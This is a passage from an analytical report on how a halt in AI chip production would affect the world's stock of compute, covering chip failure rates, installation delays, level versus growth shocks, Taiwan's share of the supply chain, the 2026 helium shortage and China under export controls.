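| Constant, 9% a year | 91% | 84% | 76% | 70% | 64% |
| Constant, 30% a year | 74% | 55% | 41% | 30% | 22% |
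| Every chip lasts exactly five years | 98% | 95% | 85% | 61% | 0% |
| Gradual wear, modelled on Titan | 99% | 96% | 89% | 77% | 59% |

For the first three years of a halt, a stock of chips with a fixed five-year life stays larger than one that loses 9% a year, but it then collapses. Chips made in the last year before the halt make up 61% of the original stock, and all of them fail during the fifth year of the halt.

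This would be hard to predict from loss records collected while the stock was growing fast. If every chip lasted exactly five years and the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, owners would lose just under 1% of their computing power a year, because the chips reaching five years old would have been made when output was about a hundredth of its present level. An analyst who treated that 1% as a constant failure rate would conclude that chips last 100 years on average.

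Assuming a fixed life is too extreme, though. The OECD manual points out that even identical assets bought at the same time are unlikely to leave service together. UNECE (2000), the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, reported that an earlier manual, then being drafted, would advise statisticians against assuming "simultaneous exit" and recommend a bell-shaped spread of retirements around the average life. With this spread, the stock collapses much less abruptly. If chips lasted five years on average with a standard deviation of one year, 78% of the stock would survive three years of a halt and 23% would survive five.

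A constant rate is better supported. The OECD manual shows that when assets of the same age have different lifespans, the group as a whole can decline by a nearly constant percentage each year, even if no single asset does. The constant rate is therefore a convenient approximation for many kinds of capital. It is riskier for AI chips in a halt, because most of the stock would grow old at the same time, with no new chips to keep the average age down.

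Evidence from the Titan supercomputer suggests a pattern between these two, since failures among its older cards rose steeply with age but did not all come at once. The last row of the table assumes that the risk of failure rises with the fourth power of age, as in the curve that Min and colleagues fitted to one type of failure. It also assumes that 60% of chips survive six years, which is Goedecke's reading for the worst positions in Titan's coolest cage. On these assumptions, the stock shrinks by 11% in three years, 41% in five and 64% in six.

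The constant 5% rate is the best guide for the first three years. It leaves 86% of the stock, close to the 89% in the Titan row. After that, gradual wear becomes more plausible than a constant rate, but its timing is a guess because nobody knows whether current accelerators have a hidden flaw like the one in Titan's resistors.

### When some factories keep running

Some factories might survive a war or be exempt from a ban. The inventory equation gives the output needed to keep the stock from shrinking, but not how many factories would still be producing.

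On a steady growth path, the stock grows at a continuous rate *g*, which is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or 0.92, when it grows 2.5-fold a year. Output must then equal (g + δ)K, enough to replace the losses, *δK*, and to add *gK* on top. If output suddenly falls to a fraction *f* of that amount, the stock changes at the rate

f(g + δ)K − δK

which is zero when f = δ/(g + δ). This break-even fraction is about 5% when *δ* is 0.05, 9% when it is 0.09 and 25% when it is 0.3. In other words, with the failure rates that the evidence supports, factories could lose more than nine tenths of their output before the stock began to shrink.

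The absolute loss is small compared with current production. At a loss rate of 5%, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, about 800,000 chips according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, would cover more than a year's losses worldwide.

If more output continues, the stock keeps growing, though far more slowly than before. If output drops by half and stays there, with losses of 5% a year, the stock grows by 42% in the first year, 28% in the second and 21% in the third. After three years, it is 2.2 times its original size, compared with 15.6 times if 2.5-fold annual growth had continued. With losses of 30% a year, it reaches 1.6 times its original size over the same period.

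Growth slows in these examples because constant output adds the same amount each year to a larger stock, while losses rise with the stock's size until the two balance. The same would happen if output stopped growing but wasn't cut. Epoch AI notes that flat spending on compute could still expand the stock for years. With output held at its former rate and losses of 5%, the stock would reach about 3.6 times its original size in three years.

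The break-even fraction stays constant only if chips fail at a constant rate. If every chip instead lasts exactly five years, the chips that need replacing on the first day of the halt are those made five years earlier, when output was 1% of its level just before the halt. Output then grew 2.5-fold a year, so the production needed to keep the stock from shrinking rises to 6% of the pre-halt level after two years, 16% after three, 40% after four and 100% after five. A surviving factory that could easily replace the failing chips at first could therefore fall far behind, even if its output stayed the same.

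### Chips already on their way

Chips sold but not yet running would delay the effect of a halt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip takes between half a quarter and two quarters to go from sale to operation, with a median of about one quarter. It applies this range to the chips that Google and Meta own. By this estimate, about 3.4 million of Google's 5.0 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, as were about 1.7 million of Meta's 2.3 million.

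Those figures are calculated from the assumed delay, not counts of working machines, and Epoch AI acknowledges that detailed evidence on the delay is scarce. The delay can also change suddenly. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months after cloud companies had received the servers. Electricity shortages can also hold up installations.

If every chip takes the same time to install, the chips running at any moment are those sold at least that long before. The table applies this to the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026, assuming the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year and ignoring failures.

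| Time from sale to operation | Share running | Running stock (million H100-equivalents) | Rise after a halt as the backlog is installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 89% | 29 | 12% |
| One quarter | 80% | 26 | 26% |
| Two quarters | 63% | 21 | 58% |

However, assuming the same delay for every chip can be misleading. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of a world where two thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and operators install the rest almost at once. With 2.5-fold growth, 60% of the chips sold would be running, so the running stock would grow by two thirds after a halt. Someone who assumed a one-year wait for every chip would instead estimate that 40% were running and that the running stock would grow 2.5-fold.

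Power shortages would enlarge the backlog, and so lengthen the period of growth after a halt, provided that the electricity eventually arrived. The backlog probably can't grow without limit, though. Epoch AI argues that buyers who can't install their chips will eventually stop ordering more, so strong sales suggest there was no severe bottleneck in the recent past. But it allows that customers may stockpile for a time to secure their future supply. Buyers who expected a halt would have an especially good reason to stockpile, so the backlog could be larger than usual when production stopped.

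The backlog also delays the point at which working compute falls below its level at the start of the halt. With a three-month delay, installing the backlog raises the running stock by about 25%, and failures then have to cancel that gain. This takes *g* times the delay, divided by *δ*, which is about nine months at a loss rate of 30%, two and a half years at 9%, and more than four and a half years at 5%.

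## When does a halt lower the level of compute, and when its growth rate?

A two-year halt in chip production could leave the world's stock of chips permanently two years behind, or only three weeks behind three years after the factories reopen, depending on how much they make once they restart. A lasting slowdown in the growth of chip output, even with no halt, would eventually set the stock back further than either.

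A level shock lowers a quantity but leaves its later growth rate unchanged. A growth shock lowers the growth rate, so the gap from the old path widens for as long as the shock lasts.

### Parallel lines and flatter lines

Level shocks and growth shocks are easiest to tell apart on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Steady growth makes a straight line, and faster growth makes a steeper one. After a level shock, the line drops and continues parallel to its old course, while after a growth shock it becomes flatter.

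If two stocks of chips both grow 2.5-fold a year and one is 6.25 times the size of the other, they seem to draw apart on a chart with a linear scale, because the larger one adds more chips each year. On a logarithmic scale the lines are parallel, which shows that the growth rates are equal.

The vertical distance between two parallel lines shows how many times smaller the lower stock is, and the horizontal distance shows how much later it reaches any given size. The growth rate links the two:

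delay = ln(old level / new level) / ln(yearly growth factor)

A given proportional loss of compute causes a shorter delay when compute grows faster. If the stock is 6.25 times smaller than it would have been and grows 2.5-fold a year, it is two years behind, since 2.5 × 2.5 is 6.25. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same shortfall would be a delay of about four and a half years.

### Four disturbances compared

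The examples below assume that chips never fail and that output and stock both grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for the chips added each quarter since 2024. Without a halt, a stock that starts at 1 would reach 2.5 after one year, 6.25 after two, 15.6 after three and 97.7 after five.

Suppose chip output stops for two years, then resumes at the rate it had on the day it stopped and again grows 2.5-fold a year. The stock of compute is still 1 when production resumes. It then follows its old path two years late, so it is always 6.25 times smaller than it would have been without the halt. The halt therefore stops growth while it lasts, but afterwards it lowers only the level of compute, not its growth rate.

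Now suppose the factories return at once to the output they would have had without the halt. The world is missing the chips it did not make in those two years, equal to 5.25 times the original stock. That number never changes, because the factories now add as many chips as they would have anyway. The stock is therefore

2.5^t − 5.25

where *t* is the number of years since the halt began. A year after the factories reopen, the stock is 10.4 instead of 15.6, or 66% of its old path. Two years later it has reached 95%. The delay shrinks from two years to five months and then to three weeks, because the missing chips become a tiny share of a much larger total.

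This rebound would require factories to make 6.25 times as much on their first day back as on their last day before the halt, and the stock would grow tenfold in a year. *GATE* includes adjustment costs for computing equipment because scaling up production meets friction in practice. A restart somewhere in between seems more natural. If output resumed at its old rate and then grew fourfold a year, it would take almost four years to return to its old path, and the stock would then still be a third below its own path.

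Suppose the growth of the compute stock falls permanently from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year. On its old path, the stock would have been 1.7 times as large after one year, 2.8 times after two and about 13 times after five. Each year of slower growth puts the stock nearly seven months further behind that path. After a little over three and a half years, it is further behind than it would be after a complete two-year halt from which output resumed where it stopped.

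The stock's growth can fall that abruptly only if output first drops by more than half. If output didn't drop but its growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the stock's growth would slow gradually. After five years, the stock would be about a sixth of what it would have been on its old path, and the gap would still be widening.

Finally, suppose a disaster destroys 90% of the installed chips while the factories keep to their old schedule. The stock falls to 0.1 and then follows 2.5^t − 0.9, so it regains its original size in about eight months. Without the disaster, it would have reached 1.9 by then. The shortfall stays at 0.9 times the original stock, compared with 5.25 times after the two-year halt.

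| Disturbance | Stock as a share of its old path after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | Delay after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year halt, output resumes where it stopped | 40% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 2 years |
| Two-year halt, output returns to its old path | 40% | 16% | 66% | 95% | 3 weeks |
| Growth falls for good to 1.5-fold a year | 60% | 36% | 22% | 8% | 2.8 years |
| 90% of chips destroyed, output continues | 64% | 86% | 94% | 99% | 4 days |

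After one year, the permanent slowdown and the destruction of nine tenths of all chips leave the stock at almost the same level, 60% and 64%, so its size alone would not show which had happened. Chip output would, because factories produce as before after the destruction but have cut production in the slowdown.

### The label depends on the quantity

A halt lowers the growth rate of the installed stock of compute for as long as it lasts. The total number of operations ever performed still rises while the stock is frozen, so it falls behind more slowly, but its growth also takes longer to recover. At the end of a two-year halt, the total would be at 45% of the path it would have followed without the halt, and the stock at 16%. If chip output then resumed where it stopped, the total would keep falling relative to that path, to 28% one year after the restart and 18% after three years, and would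 eventually approach the same 16% as the stock.

A halt delays effective compute less than it delays the stock of chips, because better algorithms also make effective compute grow. If the stock is permanently two years behind, effective compute is 11 months behind if algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year, or eight months behind if they keep improving 6-fold.

So people can correctly describe a halt as a slowdown if they are considering the stock of compute while the factories are shut, or as a one-off loss if they are considering it five years later.

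### What growth economics predicts

Lucas (1988), in *On the mechanics of economic development*, distinguished "growth effects", which change the slope of an economy's long-run path, from "level effects", which raise or lower the path without changing its slope. He warned that even sophisticated discussions confuse the two. One reason is that a level effect can take years to take full effect. In his example, an inefficiency that reduces output by 5% is removed over ten years, which adds half a percentage point to annual growth, but only for those ten years.

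Lucas took the distinction from a model that the economist Robert Solow had published three decades earlier. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow assumed that people save and invest a fixed share *s* of output and that the labour force grows at a rate *n*. If *r* is capital per worker and F(r,1) is output per worker, then

dr/dt = sF(r,1) − nr

The first term is new investment per worker, and the second is the capital needed to equip the workers who join. When capital is scarce, each machine adds a lot of output, so investment exceeds what the new workers need and *r* rises. When capital is plentiful, *r* falls. In the standard case, the economy therefore returns to the same capital per worker from any starting point, and it grows faster than usual while it rebuilds lost capital. Solow also drew production curves with two stable levels of capital per worker,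 where a large enough loss could leave an economy stuck at the lower one. Even then, output eventually grows at the rate *n*.

The saving rate has only a level effect in this model. Solow (1987) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, that a country that permanently saves more will be richer and will grow faster for a while, but its long-run growth depends on technological progress.

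West Germany after 1945 is a common illustration. According to *Using the Solow Growth Model*, an online teaching notebook, output per worker at the end of the war was less than a third of its prewar level. The country closed half the gap to its old growth path within 12 years and nearly all of it within 30. With Lucas's figures for the United States, the Solow model predicts a similar pace, with half of any gap closing in about 11 years.

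A stock of AI chips could recover much sooner. In the two examples where output returns to or stays on its old path, the proportional gap halves every nine months. This is because chip output grows so fast, not because of the high returns to scarce capital in Solow's model. A few years of normal chip production far exceeds anything lost earlier, whereas an ordinary economy adds only a few per cent a year to its machines and buildings.

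#### When the shock reaches research

Solow's economy returns to its old path because the disturbance doesn't affect technology, which drives long-run growth. In other models, it does. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2023) reviews these models. In a 1990 model by George Stadler, for example, a monetary shock reduces employment, and lower employment slows the build-up of knowledge. When the shock passes, the growth of knowledge recovers, but its level remains lower than it would have been without the shock. Economists call this kind of lasting effect hysteresis. A halt in chip production would have a similar effect if output resumed at the level where it stopped.

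There is a good deal of evidence that recessions have lasting effects of this kind. Cerra and colleagues cite a study of 122 recessions in 23 advanced economies, in which about 70% were followed by a persistent gap from the earlier trend. Spending on research and development also tends to fall in recessions, as the mechanism requires. Some models in the same review instead predict that a slump leaves the economy better off later, because it frees people and equipment for research. Solow accepted in 1987 that an economy pushed off its growth path for a long time would not return to it, and that its technology might also differ if technology responds to economic conditions.

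How long the mark lasts depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes the growth rate of the stock of ideas *A* as

(dA/dt)/A = R^λ A^(−β)

where *R* is research effort, *λ* allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. If *β* is zero, a permanent cut in research effort lowers growth for good. Jones (1995) rejected the models that imply this, because the number of scientists and engineers had risen exponentially while growth rates had stayed roughly flat. If *β* is above zero, a one-off cut in research effort lowers only the level of technology in the long run. Long-run growth then depends on how fast research effort itself grows.

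With a positive *β*, the effect of a temporary loss of research also fades, because the ideas missed during the interruption are still comparatively easy to find. The equation implies that, near the old path, the gap shrinks each year by *β* times the normal growth rate of *A*. For Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip, Jones gives growth of 35% a year and a *β* of about 0.2, so the gap would shrink by about 7% a year and take ten years to halve. If production fully recovered after a halt, the missing chips would soon stop mattering, but if the halt had also stopped research on chips, that damage would last a decade or more.

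*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) found a similar split between lasting and temporary losses when it compared the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of human capital caused a lasting drop in scientific output of 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of physical capital caused a temporary drop of 0.05 standard deviations.

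Some equipment is harder to replace, though. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) summarises Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler's research on explosions, fires and floods in laboratories. Scientists who lost generic equipment recovered quickly, but those who lost apparatus they had built up for a particular purpose published less for a long time.

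Accelerators are closer to the generic equipment, since any developer with money can normally buy more. The production lines that make them are closer to the specialised equipment, since the people who run them have tuned them. University laboratories are very different from a chip industry, but they suggest that a halt is more likely to have a lasting effect if it disperses engineers or ruins production lines than if it only leaves them idle.

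### Would better algorithms make up the lost time?

An "overhang" is progress that a pause delays and that then happens rapidly once the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes the usual version, in which a government bans AI progress for five years while chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train with far more compute, and capabilities rise quickly towards their old trend.

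A chip halt reverses the roles, because algorithms improve while the stock of chips stands still. When new chips arrive, they can run the better algorithms immediately. On this argument, progress would jump when production restarts, and the halt would cause little delay overall.

Existing chips would run new algorithms throughout the halt, so developers would already have most of the benefit by the time new chips could run them too. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute on the frozen stock reaches 9 times its starting level after two years. Without the halt, it would have grown 7.5-fold a year and reached 56 times. If chip output then resumes where it stopped, growth rises from 3-fold a year back to 7.5-fold, but effective compute remains about a sixth of what it would have been without the halt.

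If chip output returns to its old path after a halt, effective compute jumps. In the first year after the restart, the stock of chips grows about 10-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows 31-fold. This is a serious concern for anyone worried about sudden leaps in capability. However, the extra growth comes from chip production, and effective compute approaches its old path without passing it.

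The argument is stronger if some algorithms need more chips than anyone has during the halt. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained under export controls. Its final training run took 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, while a Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million chip-hours on more powerful H100s. DeepSeek's most impactful innovations worked best at large scale. If researchers found methods during a halt that paid off only on bigger systems, the gains would arrive together once new chips were available. But effective compute would have been lower during the halt than the calculation above assumes, so part of the jump would only make up for that shortfall.

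A halt could also push developers to find efficient methods that they would have overlooked if chips had stayed plentiful. Algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold to make up the whole loss from a two-year halt if chip output then resumed where it stopped. If output instead returned to its old path, a much smaller gain would be enough. Algorithms 20% more efficient than they would otherwise have been would put effective compute ahead of its old path 21 months after the restart. But a halt could instead slow algorithmic progress, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

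There is little historical evidence for a full rebound. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catch-up, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and substantial progress resumed only in 1963, when record-breaking cars began to use jet engines developed for aircraft. The record then rose rapidly for two years but did not quite return to its old trend.

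The search is weaker evidence about chip halts than about bans on AI development, because it was for technologies that paused while their main input kept improving, and a chip halt interrupts the input. Some of the proposed explanations also fit chip halts poorly. AI Impacts suggests that bans are rarely lifted completely and drive away investors and talent, but a chip shortage would make new chips more valuable.

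*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, argues that a general pause would slow chips, algorithms, infrastructure and recruitment together, leaving little unused capacity to cause a spike in progress afterwards. Its author would be much less surprised by a spike if the pause held back only one input, such as hardware production. A chip halt would be that kind of pause, but a spike would still require chip output to recover quickly. One reader replied that after a five-year delay in opening a large chip factory, the industry could not make up the lost time as it might with software. If that is right, a restart would look more like the example in which output resumes where it stopped, and most of the delay would be permanent.

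## How complete and how long would a real production halt be?

If every chip factory in Taiwan stopped, the rest of the world could probably still make about a tenth as much AI computing power as before. That would roughly replace the accelerators that fail, so the installed stock would stop growing but hardly shrink. Production could recover within months if the factories survived, but recovery would take years if other countries had to replace them.

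### From wafer to accelerator

An accelerator begins as a blank silicon wafer. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto the wafer with light, and other machines add and etch away material, layer by layer. The result is a grid of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use it. Chipmakers name each generation of this process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser transistors.

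Meanwhile, a memory company stacks thin memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a base with wiring dense enough to carry data between them at high speed. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the other advanced logic went into products such as phones and laptops. AI companies could therefore try to outbid phone makers if logic ran short, but there would be almost no buyers outside AI to outbid for CoWoS or HBM.

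TSMC makes about 90% of advanced logic chips, according to the same estimates. Samsung makes most of the rest, while SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older lithography machines. Domino Theory's *Taiwanese packaging ecosystem adjusts to AI boom* puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at 90% too. Two of the three main memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American but makes part of its memory in Taiwan.

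| Step | Taiwan | South Korea | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | Most of TSMC's 90% | Samsung, much of the other 10% | TSMC's first Arizona factory; Intel | SMIC, at about half TSMC's transistor density |
| High-bandwidth memory | Part of Micron's output | Two of the three main makers | Micron's home country, but little of its output | Early production, enough for about 240,000 accelerators in 2026 |
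| Advanced packaging | Nearly all of TSMC's 90%; also ASE | Some capacity at Amkor | Plants planned in Arizona | Some capacity at SJ Semiconductor |
| EUV machines | None | None | None | None likely before 2030 |

### What would remain without Taiwan

Packaging would limit accelerator production at first. If TSMC's plants stopped, about a tenth of the world's advanced packaging capacity would remain, and accelerator output could not exceed that share by much. A forecast DIGITIMES published in 2025 implies that more capacity would remain. It put world capacity for 2026 at 1.3 million wafers and classed 28% of this as "CoWoS-like", meaning that the processes are similar to TSMC's. However, some of those lines are also in Taiwan, where ASE, another large packaging company, has its main plants.

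Logic production would limit AI chip output less than TSMC's dominance suggests. Epoch AI puts the world's supply of advanced wafers for 2025's chips at 3.2 to 3.5 million, so AI chips used roughly 400,000. TSMC's competitors made about 10% of the total, or some 330,000. Their factories could in principle have supplied about four fifths of the logic wafers that AI chips needed that year, even without TSMC's plant in Arizona. But designers would first have to adapt their chips to another company's process, and AI companies need many more wafers now than in 2025.

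If Taiwan's factories stopped, South Korea's memory production would mostly continue, but the memory would pile up for lack of packaging. If South Korea's factories stopped instead, memory would be the bottleneck, and the world might also lose most of its accelerator output.

China's AI chip production would probably continue if Taiwan's stopped, but it is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million.

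Based on these figures, 5% to 15% of output would probably remain in the first year. The lower end would apply if foreign packaging plants also ran short of Taiwanese parts and materials, and the upper end if most of the CoWoS-like capacity turned out to be outside Taiwan and usable for large accelerators. With 10% remaining and 5% of chips failing each year, the stock would grow by about 5% in the first year instead of 2.5-fold. Losing Taiwan would therefore stop the growth of compute almost completely.

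### How long a restart would take

Even a brief stoppage would interrupt deliveries for months. Epoch AI assumes in its model that manufacturers make logic dies about 16 weeks before they ship the finished accelerators, and package them about 8 weeks before. If a stoppage ruined the wafers in progress, even undamaged factories would therefore need about four months to deliver new chips. Accelerators that had already left the packaging plants would keep reaching customers for about two months after production stopped.

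TSMC's Arizona campus is the best guide to how long it would take to replace the factories if they were destroyed. TSMC announced the project in 2020. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first factory was increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips by July 2026, after five years of construction.

TSMC is building its later factories faster. The second is due to receive its machines in the last quarter of 2026. Zhang (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October earnings call, that volume production there is now due in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned and less than a year after the first machines arrive. On the same call, TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028. TSMC therefore expects to go from announcement to production in less than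 two years at home, where it has experienced engineers and suppliers nearby. That is less than half the time its first factory in a new country took.

In a much bleaker forecast that circulated in 2022, the loss of Taiwan's chip industry would push world microprocessor production back to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Two American semiconductor specialists gave the reasons in an interview that year. New factories would take at least a few years to build, with no guarantee of matching TSMC's yields, the share of dies on each wafer that work. Engineers in Taiwan hold much of the necessary knowledge and might be unable or unwilling to work elsewhere. One specialist concluded that the world would be at least a decade behind. Samsung's and Intel's factories also rely on Taiwanese materials, which would take years to replace.

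Critics of such forecasts replied that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC, and Intel about two. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* contrasts the 15-year figure with a report's estimate that other companies could catch up with TSMC in 20 months.

These positions are partly about different things. A lag of one or two generations describes how good a chip the remaining factories could make, and the critics are right about that. The H100 and Blackwell both use 4-nanometre-class processes, which TSMC already runs in Arizona, so the world would not go back to the technology of the early 2000s. But the lag doesn't measure how many chips those factories could make. A group of forecasters who expected a delay of a handful of years listed what Nvidia would have to do to move to Samsung: bid for capacity already promised to others, rework its designs to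 suit Samsung's process, have new masks made (the templates for the circuit pattern) and solve the early yield problems. Samsung would then still have to build factories to take on TSMC's other customers.

Developments since 2022 have weakened the case for a 15-year setback. One is TSMC's Arizona factory. Another is progress at Samsung, which has improved its yields at 2 nanometres and started producing 4-nanometre base dies for the newest HBM, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. On December 4, 2026, TSMC broke ground on its fifth factory in Arizona. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) reports plans for at least six advanced factories there, as well as packaging plants and a research centre. But GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that the new factory has no public production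 date.

Taiwan's share may not fall much in the next few years, because TSMC is expanding faster there than abroad. According to Zhang, the company plans 13 new factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan, and five or six abroad.

Packaging could recover sooner than logic. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose almost fivefold in two years, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. If other companies started with a tenth of the old capacity and expanded at the same rate, they would have about half of it after two years. This is optimistic, because TSMC had its own engineers and an undamaged supply chain. It seems more likely that output would recover to half its former level in two to four years, and fully in perhaps five, than that recovery would take either 20 months or 15 years.

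### What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz did

The war between Iran, the United States and Israel that began in February 2026 tested how easily the loss of an essential input stops chip production. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. This cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers and as an inert gas.

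Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) predicted that AI chip production would continue even if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many months. Taiwan and South Korea generate 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and gas prices in Asia had risen by about 70%. But TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, while its operating margin was above 50%. Epoch AI calculated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten TSMC's factories. It also expected governments to ration other businesses first.

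Epoch AI made a similar argument about helium, but with less confidence. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's supply, by one estimate, so if a third disappeared, the makers of AI chips and HBM could outbid less profitable users. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan was more exposed than any other major buyer because it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

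The shortage continued past the spring. By July, chipmakers in Asia had turned to American helium. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) describes this as a new dependence on one supplier. China banned helium exports the same month, after Intel's chief executive had warned in June that the gas was an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). In October, the US government added helium to its list of critical materials.

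Chip production held up anyway. TSMC's revenue rose 16% from the second quarter to the third, to $46.7 billion, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the company's record profit to demand for AI. TSMC raised its forecast for the year's revenue growth to about 44%. Higher prices probably explain only part of the growth. Zeng reports that TSMC's wafer prices rose by more than 5%, and the rest of the growth would have come from selling more wafers or more advanced ones.

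In November about 30% of the world's helium was still unavailable. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had heard of no company closing a plant. But the shortage did affect smaller firms such as Polar Semiconductor, a manufacturer in Minnesota, where one of three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

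Epoch AI's prediction was therefore correct, and the reason should apply to other inputs with many users. AI chips are so profitable that their makers can pay almost any price for gas, power or chemicals, so other buyers go short instead. The chip shortage during the pandemic also mainly affected cheap, older kinds of chip. High profits would help much less if CoWoS packaging or HBM ran short, because AI chips already use nearly all of both. They would also help little if the factories were damaged.

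### China as a partial case

Since 2022, US export controls have restricted China's access to advanced accelerators and the machines that make them. Chinese developers have kept their existing chips running and added others more slowly than their American rivals, so their progress offers some evidence about what a wider halt would do.

China's stock of AI chips is uncertain because much of it arrived illegally. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. That implies a stock of around 2 million, or a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by then.

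Huawei's expected output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would increase that stock by about 44% in 2026. That is close to the growth in the earlier example where world output fell by half, so China's situation is more like a reduction in supply than a halt.

Some of this output also depends on foreign parts that will run out. HBM is Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. About half would use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity, and another third would rely on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

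Chinese models have nonetheless improved quickly. The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17.5–31.6 percentage points in early 2023 to 2.7 points in 2026, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by the website *US vs China*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

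Smuggling has increased Chinese developers' supply of chips by about half, so they are less short of compute than the controls were meant to leave them. Their experience is therefore weaker evidence that AI progress needs few new chips.

They also rent accelerators abroad, which do not count towards China's stock. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents in American companies' data centres. This would increase the compute available to them by a third at the low end and make it more than five times as large at the high end. That range is too wide to determine how much progress China has achieved per chip.

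Copying weakens the inference further. Chinese developers can read published research, study how American products behave and train their own models on those products' answers. This lets them reach a known result with far less experimentation than its discoverers needed. In a worldwide halt, the leading developers would also be short of new chips and would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

China's experience is better evidence about how long it takes to build a chip industry. Despite years of effort and strong government support, SMIC's best process packs transistors about half as densely as the 3-nanometre process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that importing 3 million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing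 power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The pessimists' estimate of a decade therefore looks realistic for a country that has to replace the whole supply chain. If Taiwan's factories were the only loss, other countries could still buy machines from ASML and memory from South Korea, so they should recover sooner.

### Deliberate halts

Governments could also agree to halt accelerator production. Such a ban could be more complete than a halt caused by a war over Taiwan, because it could also cover Samsung, Intel and Huawei. It would also be easier to reverse, because the factories and their staff would still be there. Inspectors could concentrate on HBM and advanced packaging, which have few uses besides accelerators, so the lines that make phone processors could stay open.

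The most detailed proposal for an international halt to AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, and it does not ban new chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would find existing accelerators and move them into monitored data centres, and would track new ones from the factory to make sure they went there too. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else.

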